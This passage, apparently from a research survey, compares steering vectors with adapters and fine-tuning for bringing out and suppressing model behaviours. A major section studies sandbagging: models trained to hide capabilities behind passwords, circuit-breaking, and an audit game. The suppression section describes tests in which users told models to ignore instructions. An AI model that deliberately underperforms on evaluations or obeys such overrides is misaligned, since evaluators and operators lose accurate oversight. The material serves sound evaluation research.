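Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718. It can make any weight change that a LoRA can, so the training must be responsible for the low score, not a limit on what the weights can express. It ran for 500 steps, the same number as LoRA, or 2,000 examples at the default batch size of four. It also used bfloat16, a number format that can round away very small weight changes. More steps, more data or greater precision might have helped. A longer run might also have produced a gap between the LoRA and the vectors, so their tie is established only for short training runs.

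The choice of tasks also affects the results. All 17 tasks have labelled answers, and most offer a choice between a few options. Over a third of the total gain came from two tasks that involve sorting articles by topic. On one of these, DBpedia, accuracy rose from 0.511 to 0.985 with the shift adapter. A model that can write about companies and plants can presumably recognise articles about them, and mainly needs to learn which labels to use. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, a model that lacks the facts would have to learn them. Both methods raised accuracy there only from 0.508 to 0.543. The LoRA matched the vectors on this task partly because neither method taught the models many medical facts.

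### Does adaptation only bring out what is already there?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly draws on expertise that the base model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning for mathematics. Their reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. A shift adapter adds the same vectors to every input.
2. The frozen model must therefore compute every difference between the answers to two questions.
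3. Shift adapters raise accuracy on new questions, which have different answers.
4. So the frozen model already had the ability to find those answers.
5. LoRA gains no more than a shift adapter, and solves mostly the same questions.
6. So LoRA, too, brings out an existing ability and does not teach a new one.

By construction, the frozen model computes every difference between two answers, but this doesn't quite show that the model already had the ability. A vector can push activations into a region they never reach on ordinary text, where the frozen layers may do something they have never done before. The vector may also contain new information for those layers to use. The bias-only study assumes that a vector can only amplify features the network already has, which is close to the conclusion the study is meant to support.

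The conclusion about LoRA is even weaker as a general claim. Equal accuracy on these tasks suggests that LoRA added little that a constant vector couldn't, but a different task or longer training might use more of what an adapter can do. A better test would use a model that can't already do the task.

### Testing the argument on a half-trained model

The partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B provide such a test. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs and shift adapters on the finished model's answers to 160 questions, to make each checkpoint answer in the 42 non-Latin writing systems mentioned earlier. They counted a writing system as a success if it appeared in most of the answers to 40 new questions.

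After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRAs already succeeded with at least 40 writing systems, while shift adapters managed only 7 or 8 (5 or 6 in the paper's appendix). None of the learning rates tested narrowed the gap. Shift adapters caught up gradually as pretraining continued, reaching 22 writing systems after 21 billion tokens, 30 after 55 billion and 38 to 41 after 105 billion, when the two methods were about level. Pythia-12B showed the same pattern. After 2.1 billion tokens, LoRAs produced at least 39 of 40 writing systems and shift adapters produced none.

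One would expect this if LoRA can teach an ability and a constant vector can only elicit an existing one. However, the evidence that the model lacked the ability at 9 billion tokens is largely that constant vectors, including the LoRA's own shared component, failed to elicit it. Two worked examples in the prompt elicited 16 writing systems at that checkpoint, about twice as many as the shift adapters did. The model may have partly copied from the examples, but the result suggests that it had abilities the constant vectors failed to elicit.

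It also seems unlikely that 160 answers could teach Thai from nothing. The test checked for the right script and rejected repetitive text, but did not assess the quality of the Thai. LoRA may therefore have strengthened a partial ability, or taught the model to produce the characters without much command of the language. The earlier experiment on sorting made-up words is less ambiguous, because classifiers measured what the model represented before anyone trained a vector.

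Results on the accuracy tasks were different at the same checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the three text-classification tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.86 with the shift adapter and 0.88 with LoRA. On the other 14 tasks, neither method did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. LoRA couldn't teach the unfinished model these 14 tasks, at least with this amount of training. Its tie with the shift adapter in finished models is therefore little evidence of how much LoRA could teach with more training.

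### Ciphers and lookup tables

A base model cannot already know a cipher invented for an experiment. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on two tasks with invented mappings. One was to replace the first letter of an input according to an arbitrary substitution, and the other was to answer with the word that a random table assigned to that letter. In five models from four families, the adapters scored 0.08 to 0.38 higher on both tasks than always giving the most common answer, and did about as well as LoRA.

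Constant vectors can also store ordinary text. After training on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, shift adapters recovered 56% of the benefit of having the passage in the prompt, compared with 61% for LoRA. Both results contradict the assumption that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains.

The researchers tested examples left out of training to distinguish elicited abilities from memorised ones. They count an ability as elicited if a constant vector also works on new inputs, and as memorised if it works only on the training items. The cipher failed this test, as did the lookup table described earlier. After training on eight examples, a shift adapter handled 69% of inputs that began with a letter from those examples and none of the others. LoRA also failed on table entries left out of its training.

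Averaging is another way to test whether vectors trained on separate examples have mostly memorised those examples or found a common direction for a behaviour. It should dilute what each vector memorised but preserve a direction they share. Gröger and colleagues averaged three shift adapters, each trained on a different set of eight examples. For traits such as answering in French, the average kept 59% of the gain from full training, compared with 47% for a single adapter. For the lookup table, the average kept 7%, compared with 10% for a single adapter.

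Even a lookup table involves some eliciting, though, because the model has to perform the lookup. To separate this operation from the entries, the researchers trained 24 shift adapters on different tables with the same 50 keys and averaged them, which should largely cancel the entries and leave what the adapters had in common. The researchers then kept this average in the model and trained further vectors to store the entries of a new table.

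- With only the average, the models invented an entry in 98% of their answers.
- With only the stored entries, they wrote ordinary text.
- With the average and another table's stored entries, they returned that other table's entries 99% of the time.

The separation was less clean when the average came from 24 adapters not used to train the stored entries. This average retrieved the right entry 77% of the time overall, but only 34% in SmolLM2-1.7B. Still, the experiment shows that one set of constant vectors can both elicit an existing operation and supply new information for it to use. The claim that adaptation only elicits is therefore false, although eliciting may well account for most of the gain on the 17 accuracy tasks.

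### Making base models reason

Reasoning models learn to write out long solutions before they answer. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether base models could already carry out the individual steps in these solutions, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, then trained one vector per category to make the base model produce that kind of step.

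The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small trained network set its strength. This method differs greatly from ordinary steering because the vector changes from token to token and the reasoning model has to keep running.

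The result depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's solutions, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. That figure matches their table only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

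The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems:

| Training of the reasoning model | Reasoning model | Steered base model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| Distillation | 97.5% | 66.4% | 14.8% |

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new steps. The image-generation experiments described earlier also suggest this, since constant vectors recovered less of the gain from supervised training than from reinforcement learning.

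Control experiments show that the choice of vector mattered. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Adding a vector from a random category recovered 20% to 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the models perform worse than the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean the vectors were badly trained. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered 83% to 95% of the gap on MATH500 in the two smaller models but only 50% to 60% in the two larger ones, so larger models may have learned more than timing. The behaviours that reasoning models use more than ordinary models do may also not be the most useful ones, since *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they were not the best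 predictors of success.

The reward-trained vectors for mathematics also complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches timing. A constant vector does not encode timing, yet in Sinii and colleagues' experiments one vector per layer recovered about 96% of the gain from full training. In those models, the frozen network must have supplied the timing as well as the steps. Small changes were also effective in a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

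## Bringing out a capability a model was trained to hide

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards each model needs. If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the test understates what the model can do, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A model might come to avoid showing its dangerous capabilities, someone might deliberately train it to fail the tests, or a developer might try to remove a capability and succeed only in hiding it. Steering and fine-tuning are both possible ways to find out whether a model with a low score lacks the ability or is withholding it.

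### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so an experimenter can check how close a method gets to that score without using the password. A common measure is the share of the gap recovered:

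(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 90% with it, a method that raises the score without the password to 83% has recovered 90% of the gap (63 of 70 percentage points).

Greenblatt and colleagues locked 7-billion-parameter models, training them to hide their ability in coding, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single answer letter contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked others too, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were much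 less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on a weaker model's often incorrect answers outperformed the weaker model, but many still scored far below what they achieved with the password. This is a problem for evaluators if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

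Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. In a toy task, unlocking small models that had been locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning.

### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models. They also tested *circuit-broken* models, which are trained further to change their internal activations when the password is missing. The tasks were code generation and multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

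According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues could elicit hidden abilities with prompting and with fine-tuning, but not by adding a steering vector. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. They therefore advised evaluators to fine-tune wherever possible.

Fine-tuning requires correct answers to train on and reveals little about where in the model the ability is blocked. Le and colleagues suspected that steering had failed because of how and where the experimenters applied the vector, and that a single direction might still be enough to bring out the ability.

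### Setting a coordinate instead of adding to it

Their method, *reference-grafting*, starts from the difference of means between activations with and without the password, recorded on about 40 questions and scaled to length 1. Call this direction v. The *coordinate* of an activation h along v is the dot product h·v. Instead of adding to this coordinate, grafting sets it to a fixed value t:

h' = h − (h·v)v + tv

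Here t is the average coordinate when the password is present.

In one locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average coordinate was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Le and colleagues set the coordinate to a series of values between these two and measured accuracy on new questions. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. The midpoint of the rise was 0.61 of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one:

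−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ +31

Adding 40 to the locked coordinate brings it only to +12. Most of the rise lies between roughly +15 and +46, so adding 40 has almost no effect, and an experimenter who tried only small strengths might conclude that the direction was useless. Setting the coordinate to +68 unlocks the model. Setting it to zero (directional ablation) also leaves it below that range. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation recovered 34% of the gap on average, with large differences between runs, while setting the coordinate to its unlocked value recovered 98%.

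However, adding 96 would also move the average locked activation to +68, so the example shows only that an additive push must be strong enough. Le and colleagues' main comparison has no additive vector with a tuned strength, so it doesn't show how much setting the coordinate helps. In principle, setting has two advantages. It takes every locked activation to +68, whereas adding 96 to one that starts at −50 brings it only to +46. Setting also avoids overshooting when an experimenter edits several layers, because a push at one layer carries forward to the next, where a second addition could move the coordinate too far.

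Grafting adds (t − h·v)v, whose size depends on h, so it is not a steering vector in the strict sense. It is the same edit as the version of LoReFT that replaces a coordinate with a fixed value. Grafting's success is therefore evidence that editing one direction per layer can unlock a model, but not that adding a constant vector can.

#### Eleven locked models

Le and colleagues used rank-16 adapters to lock eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For each model, they selected five layers to edit, adding one at a time. At each step they chose the layer that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to those with the password. These are the results, as the percentage of the gap recovered on new questions:

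| Method | Range across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94 to 101 |
| Fine-tuning | 90 to 103 |
| Setting the coordinate to zero | 6 to 101 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0 to 3 |
| Grafting along a random direction | 0 to 1 |

The choice of layers could also explain some earlier failures of steering. In Llama-3-8B, grafting at the five selected layers recovered 100% of the gap, compared with 74% at five random layers and only 45% at every layer in the upper two thirds of the model.

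Le and colleagues also tested three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 94% in the base version of Mistral, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. It had recovered 99% in the Gemma-2-9B that Le and colleagues locked themselves, so the weaker result must come from the lock or the questions rather than from Gemma. These results overturn the earlier conclusion about steering for the two Mistral models, but only partly for Gemma.

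The evidence on code is less direct, because Le and colleagues built their own locks for it. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialised in coding. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and cut accuracy with the password by 22 percentage points. Simply setting the coordinate to zero recovered more than 90% of the gap in two of the coding models, which suggests that their locks were easy to undo. Le and colleagues don't claim that grafting would work on harder code locks.

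The multiple-choice locks may also have been easy to undo. Each was a low-rank adapter trained on one narrow behaviour, and such adapters often push different inputs in similar directions. A single direction might undo them more easily than a behaviour learned throughout a model's training. In a test with no password, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-1.5B answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap there as well. But when they used the same training on a model that wrote free-form answers, in three of the four usable runs no graft worked while keeping the text fluent.

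### Where the honest state comes from

Unlike fine-tuning, grafting requires activations recorded while the model is showing the hidden ability. In these experiments, the password made the model show it, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need another way to elicit the ability.

A few recordings are enough: directions computed from two questions per condition recovered 97% of the gap, and five recovered all of it. The recordings can also come from a harmless task. In models locked on both school science and hazardous biology, a direction computed from the science questions unlocked the biology. However, the direction has to be computed from the same kind of sandbagging it is meant to undo. A direction computed from a prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly recovered about 0% of the gap in models locked by fine-tuning. A direction that Le and colleagues estimated without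 the password recovered only about 28%.

*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) replaces the honest recordings with a few correct answers. For each four-choice question with a known answer, the method sets a target in which the model's raw score for the correct answer is 5 above its highest score for a wrong one. It then searches for a single vector x that, when added at one layer, moves the scores on all the questions towards these targets. When x is small, the scores change by approximately Jx, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to x. With 40 questions there are 160 scores, but x has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, so many different vectors could produce the same change.

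The method builds x in 40 small steps, recalculating J at each one. The most successful version uses only the five directions in which a push changes the scores most. It then treats the shifted activations as if they came from an honest model, computes a direction and a target coordinate from them, and grafts as before. Restricting the method to five directions prevents overfitting. A version that matched the targets exactly averaged 92% on the 40 labelled questions but 61% on new ones, while the restricted version averaged 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones.

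Tan and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each locked once by a prompt and once by an adapter. With 40 labels, the average accuracy on new science questions was:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Locked | 5% |
| Activation Flow | 85% |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 88% |
| Honest | 92% |

The LoRA adapter had about 10.1 million parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 3,584 for the Activation Flow graft. The two methods usually had similar results, but on the Mistral model locked by a prompt, LoRA reached 88% and Activation Flow 69%.

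The vector x is close to a trained vector because derivatives of the model's output determine it, although Tan and colleagues describe their method as working without fine-tuning. An evaluator with 40 correct answers could also train an adapter. Activation Flow's advantage is that it leaves the weights unchanged and produces one direction that a researcher can examine.

That direction was almost perpendicular to the honest one, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. In the Mistral model locked by an adapter, grafting along the honest direction at one layer left accuracy at 2%, while Activation Flow raised it to 72%. Several unrelated directions can therefore unlock the same model, and the difference between its honest and locked activations isn't always one of them.

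### Editing attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that change most when it sandbags. They ran each model on the same questions with an honest prompt and with a prompt encouraging wrong answers, and measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of attention heads varied together. They connected the quarter of pairs that were most strongly related, then sorted the heads into groups with many internal connections. Sandbagging reduced the connections within groups in all four models.

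They then set the outputs of the heads that had lost the most connections to zero at the last prompt token. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model told to sandbag, this raised MMLU accuracy from about 24% to 53%, while zeroing random heads gave 22%. The heads therefore helped cause the underperformance.

A trained version of the method replaces the output z of each selected head with

z' = gz + u(w·z)

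where g is a number and u and w are vectors learned from correct answers. Training starts with g and u at zero, so the head initially contributes nothing. This formula adds no constant, and everything in it depends on the head's output. The edit is thus much closer to a small rank-1 adapter than to a steering vector, and comparing it with LoRA mainly tests whether a few well-chosen places for training are better than many. With four demonstrations, it reached 71% on the same Mistral model, compared with 65% for LoRA and 68% for full fine-tuning. Its results also varied less between runs.

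Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the Elicitation Game's Mistral models. Without the password, they had no honest state to record, so they began the model's reply with a phrase committing it to the correct answer and used that as a substitute. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
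| Opening phrase | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained head edits | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, the trained head edits beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin but did no better than five worked examples in the prompt. The poor results for fine-tuning are surprising, since it worked well for Greenblatt and colleagues and for Le and colleagues. The training data may be the reason. All the demonstrations came from MMLU, and the tests on prompted models used only four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred multiple-choice questions. The comparison shows that head edits can make better use of very little data, but it does not show that fine-tuning fails on these models.

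### Circuit-broken models

Circuit-breaking is the clearest limit on grafting so far. When Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking to a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of the gap that grafting recovered fell from 99% to −11%, meaning grafting made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Accuracy with the password had fallen by no more than 4 percentage points, so the ability was still there, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter restored the ordinary lock.

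More flexible fixed edits also failed. Le and colleagues fitted a linear map from the locked activations to the unlocked ones. The map reproduced the unlocked activations closely, and almost perfectly along the direction that had controlled the original lock, but it recovered at most 2% of the gap. They explain that circuit-breaking acts again on every forward pass and so disrupts the repaired activations downstream. An ordinary lock is also present on every pass, so the important difference must be that a circuit-broken model's later layers undo the repair. This is an interpretation of the failures, and Le and colleagues limit it to the edits they tested.

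A model can score well on multiple-choice questions even when the text it writes is incoherent. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the scores for the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. Ordinary password-locked models from the same benchmark stayed coherent after grafting, so this problem does not explain their high scores.

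The head study had more success with fine-tuning on its circuit-broken base model. The two studies' figures don't directly conflict, because the studies used different models and training data, and one reports accuracy while the other reports the share of a gap. But the figures suggest that circuit-breaking can be much harder to overcome in some models than in others.

### Auditing for sandbagging

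An evaluator also needs to know which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in a game between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the second team. The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been made.

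At first, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the five models. They classified only one correctly. Prompting was particularly misleading because it raised the scores of harmless models by as much as those of sandbagging ones. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

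The investigators were then allowed to fine-tune the models, and for each test they trained the model repeatedly on a single correct answer written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with the password, and the investigators correctly identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test where the other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

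Training was less reliable for detection, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. One harmless model gained 10 points on a science test, which they mistook for evidence of sandbagging. They also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which would exaggerate any model's gains. Oak's gain was misleading too. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock.

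Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers, for now, train models on correct answers to the kind of task being tested, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Training on a different task is a poor substitute. It worked on Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but had no effect on Oak, which underperformed on one. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that demonstrations from unlocked subjects helped little.

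A grafted direction from a harmless task might fail on a model like Oak for the same reason. In Le and colleagues' successful transfers within a model, the lock covered both tasks, so locked and unlocked activations differed on the harmless task too. Oak didn't underperform on its other tasks, so activations recorded on those tasks might not show this difference.

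## Suppressing a behaviour

An operator may want a model to stop flattering users, inventing facts or acting differently during a test. A steering vector can suppress such a behaviour while the model runs, and an adapter can do so by changing the weights.

### Ways to suppress

The simplest operation is to subtract a steering vector v:

h' = h − αv

This moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it showed the behaviour. *Directional ablation* instead removes whatever component an activation has along v. If v has length 1,

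h' = h − (h·v)v

and the coordinate along v becomes zero for every input. *One-sided nulling*, which RePS uses during training, does this only when the coordinate is positive. The change that ablation makes, −(h·v)v, has the form (a·x)b with a = v and b = −v. Ablation is therefore a rank-1 adapter that needs no training of its own.

An experimenter can also train an adapter against the behaviour, for example by direct preference optimisation with replies that lack the behaviour as the preferred ones. Alternatively, the experimenter can train an adapter to produce the behaviour and then subtract its weights at some scale s:

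W' = W − sBA

Suppose that the behaviour corresponds to the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0), and that an adapter trained to produce it adds half of each activation's first coordinate along that axis. Three activations, from one that shows the behaviour strongly to one that doesn't show it, change as follows:

| Operation | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4v | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) | (−7, 2) |
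| Ablate v | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Null v on one side | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Subtract the adapter (s = 1) | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |

Subtraction leaves some of the behaviour in the first activation. It also pushes the third, which needed no change, to a value the model may never produce on ordinary text. Ablation moves the third activation too, but towards the behaviour. It also assumes that a coordinate of zero means the behaviour is absent. In one of Le and colleagues' password-locked models, a coordinate of zero matched neither the locked nor the unlocked state.

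### Why suppression is not elicitation in reverse

Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on different prompts and found that several nearly perpendicular ones can elicit the same behaviour. Adding any one of them can elicit it, but removing one may leave the others intact. Refusal may be a partial exception, since researchers have found that in chat models it depends largely on a single direction.

Suppressing a behaviour leaves open what the model should do instead. For example, a model could stop flattering users because it now writes gibberish, so a test of suppression also has to score the rest of the reply. A single reply is enough to show that a model can produce a behaviour, but an operator who wants to remove it needs it to be absent on every prompt, including prompts that ask for it.

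Some evidence suggests that strengthening useful activations works better than weakening unhelpful ones. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, rescale up to 100 individual entries of a model's activations, chosen because they consistently differ between correct and incorrect answers. For comparison, they scaled down the entries that differed least. These are the accuracies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on three commonsense benchmarks, in percent:

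| Method | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 70.5 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| Suppression | 73.4 | 71.6 | 53.1 |
| Promotion | 75.6 | 82.8 | 53.3 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the way language models form predictions, which earlier work describes as mostly raising the scores of likely tokens. But the gap is large only on COPA, and the comparison provides little evidence about unwanted behaviours, because the suppressed entries were those least connected to the task and turning them down could not help much. The promotion method also reduces or reverses entries that are usually higher for incorrect answers, so it includes some suppression.

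Subtracting a difference of means moves activations away from the examples with the behaviour and towards the examples without it. If the movement towards the examples without the behaviour matters more, the choice of those examples should have a large effect on how well subtraction works.

### Trained vectors against prompts

In their RePS study, Wu and colleagues took the vectors they had trained to add AXBENCH concepts and applied them with negative strengths. They rewrote the test instructions so that each one called for the concept, and replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c. A reply scores well if it avoids the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The competing prompt told the model to avoid the concept. The average scores, out of 2, were:

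| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |

Prompting suppressed concepts best in every case, including at layer 10 of the 2B model, where the RePS vector had been better than prompting at adding them. Of the two training objectives, RePS gave the better vector for adding a concept at all four Gemma-2 sites but the slightly worse one for suppressing it, even though only RePS included suppression in its training. How well a vector elicits a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well it suppresses one. The table leaves out the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how much of each score is due to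 the vector or prompt.

The vectors did better than prompting when users tried to override the restriction. Wu and colleagues tested 20 concepts that a program could check, similar to the formatting rules in system prompts, and had the user tell the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734, while the prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. On Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding scores were 0.870, 0.427 and 0.171. Prompting did worse in larger models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to larger models following instructions more readily, including the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones.

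Wu and colleagues conclude that the vectors were more robust in all four models, but the result depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31, while the better prompt scored 0.561. In a second attack on Gemma-3-12B, the prompt contained many examples of the model breaking its rule. The vector clearly beat an instruction placed before the user's message, but only matched one placed after it.

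A user can argue against an instruction in the prompt but can't switch off a steering vector or an adapter by sending a message. Wu and colleagues trained their RePS adapters with negative scales for suppression, but didn't test LoRA on it. They list this omission among the study's limitations.

Few other studies compare a vector and an adapter at suppressing the same behaviour. The closest are Cao and colleagues' power-seeking test, which used an adapter trained only to increase the behaviour, and the early dispute over sycophancy, which involved no adapter. There is no good evidence yet on whether a vector or a well-trained adapter suppresses behaviour better.

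### Subtracting a trait or preventing it

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are differences in a model's mean activations between answers with and without a character trait, such as sycophancy, "evil" or a tendency to hallucinate. The team countered traits that a model picks up from fine-tuning either by subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations at run time or by *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards.

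Adding a trait's steering vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from acquiring the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 1 along the trait's direction, and the training data fit best when it is 6. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to add 5. If the experimenter adds 5 throughout training, fine-tuning does not need to shift the coordinate, which returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the experimenter adds 8, fine-tuning changes the weights to subtract 3, and removing the vector leaves the coordinate at −2, lower than before training.

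Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two approaches while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts that postdate its training data. Teaching a model new facts may also make it more likely to state things it is unsure of, so they used the hallucination vector. For each approach, they found the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

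| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% |
| Vector subtracted afterwards (strength 2.0) | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning (strength 1.25) | 79% |

Subtraction also substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not. Because both methods reached the same level of hallucination, this comparison is fairer than most. It favours applying a vector during training over using one to correct the trained model. The comparison doesn't include an adapter trained directly against hallucination, for example on questions that the model should decline to answer.

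Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that didn't encourage any of the traits. The steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU scores. The arithmetic above predicts this overshoot, because training still had to cancel the added vector even though the data didn't push the weights toward any trait.

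#### Later tests

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering with rank-64 adapters, adding the vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge rated the model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. After training on moderately evil data, the score was 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it; after training on strongly evil data, it was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. A random vector and a sycophancy vector, both scaled to the same length, gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

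The method also reduced a trait that a model already had. When Grant and colleagues gave a strongly evil model more evil training, adding the vector left its score 61 points lower than training without it. *Inoculation prompting* adds a prompt asking for the trait during training and drops it afterwards. It changed the score by less than one point in the same test, although single fixed prompts did somewhat better in other tests.

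The protection also interfered with learning harmless traits. In another experiment, every evil training reply was in capital letters. The trained model's answers were 99.4% upper case without the vector, and 50.8% with it at the strength used in the main tests. Higher strengths blocked nearly all of the evil, but also blocked the capitals. An operator who uses this method on tainted data could lose much of what they want the model to learn.

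Grant and colleagues also measured the gradients and found that ordinary training on evil data pushed activations further along the persona vector. Adding the vector reversed that push, as expected from the simple arithmetic. But preventative steering still gave some protection when they removed the part of the gradient along the vector, so the arithmetic isn't a complete explanation.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker suppression in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on data full of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength tested, preventative steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Tang and Murillo's team added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added vectors at every layer. The team's training data also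 displayed the trait directly, unlike Chen and Arditi's. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

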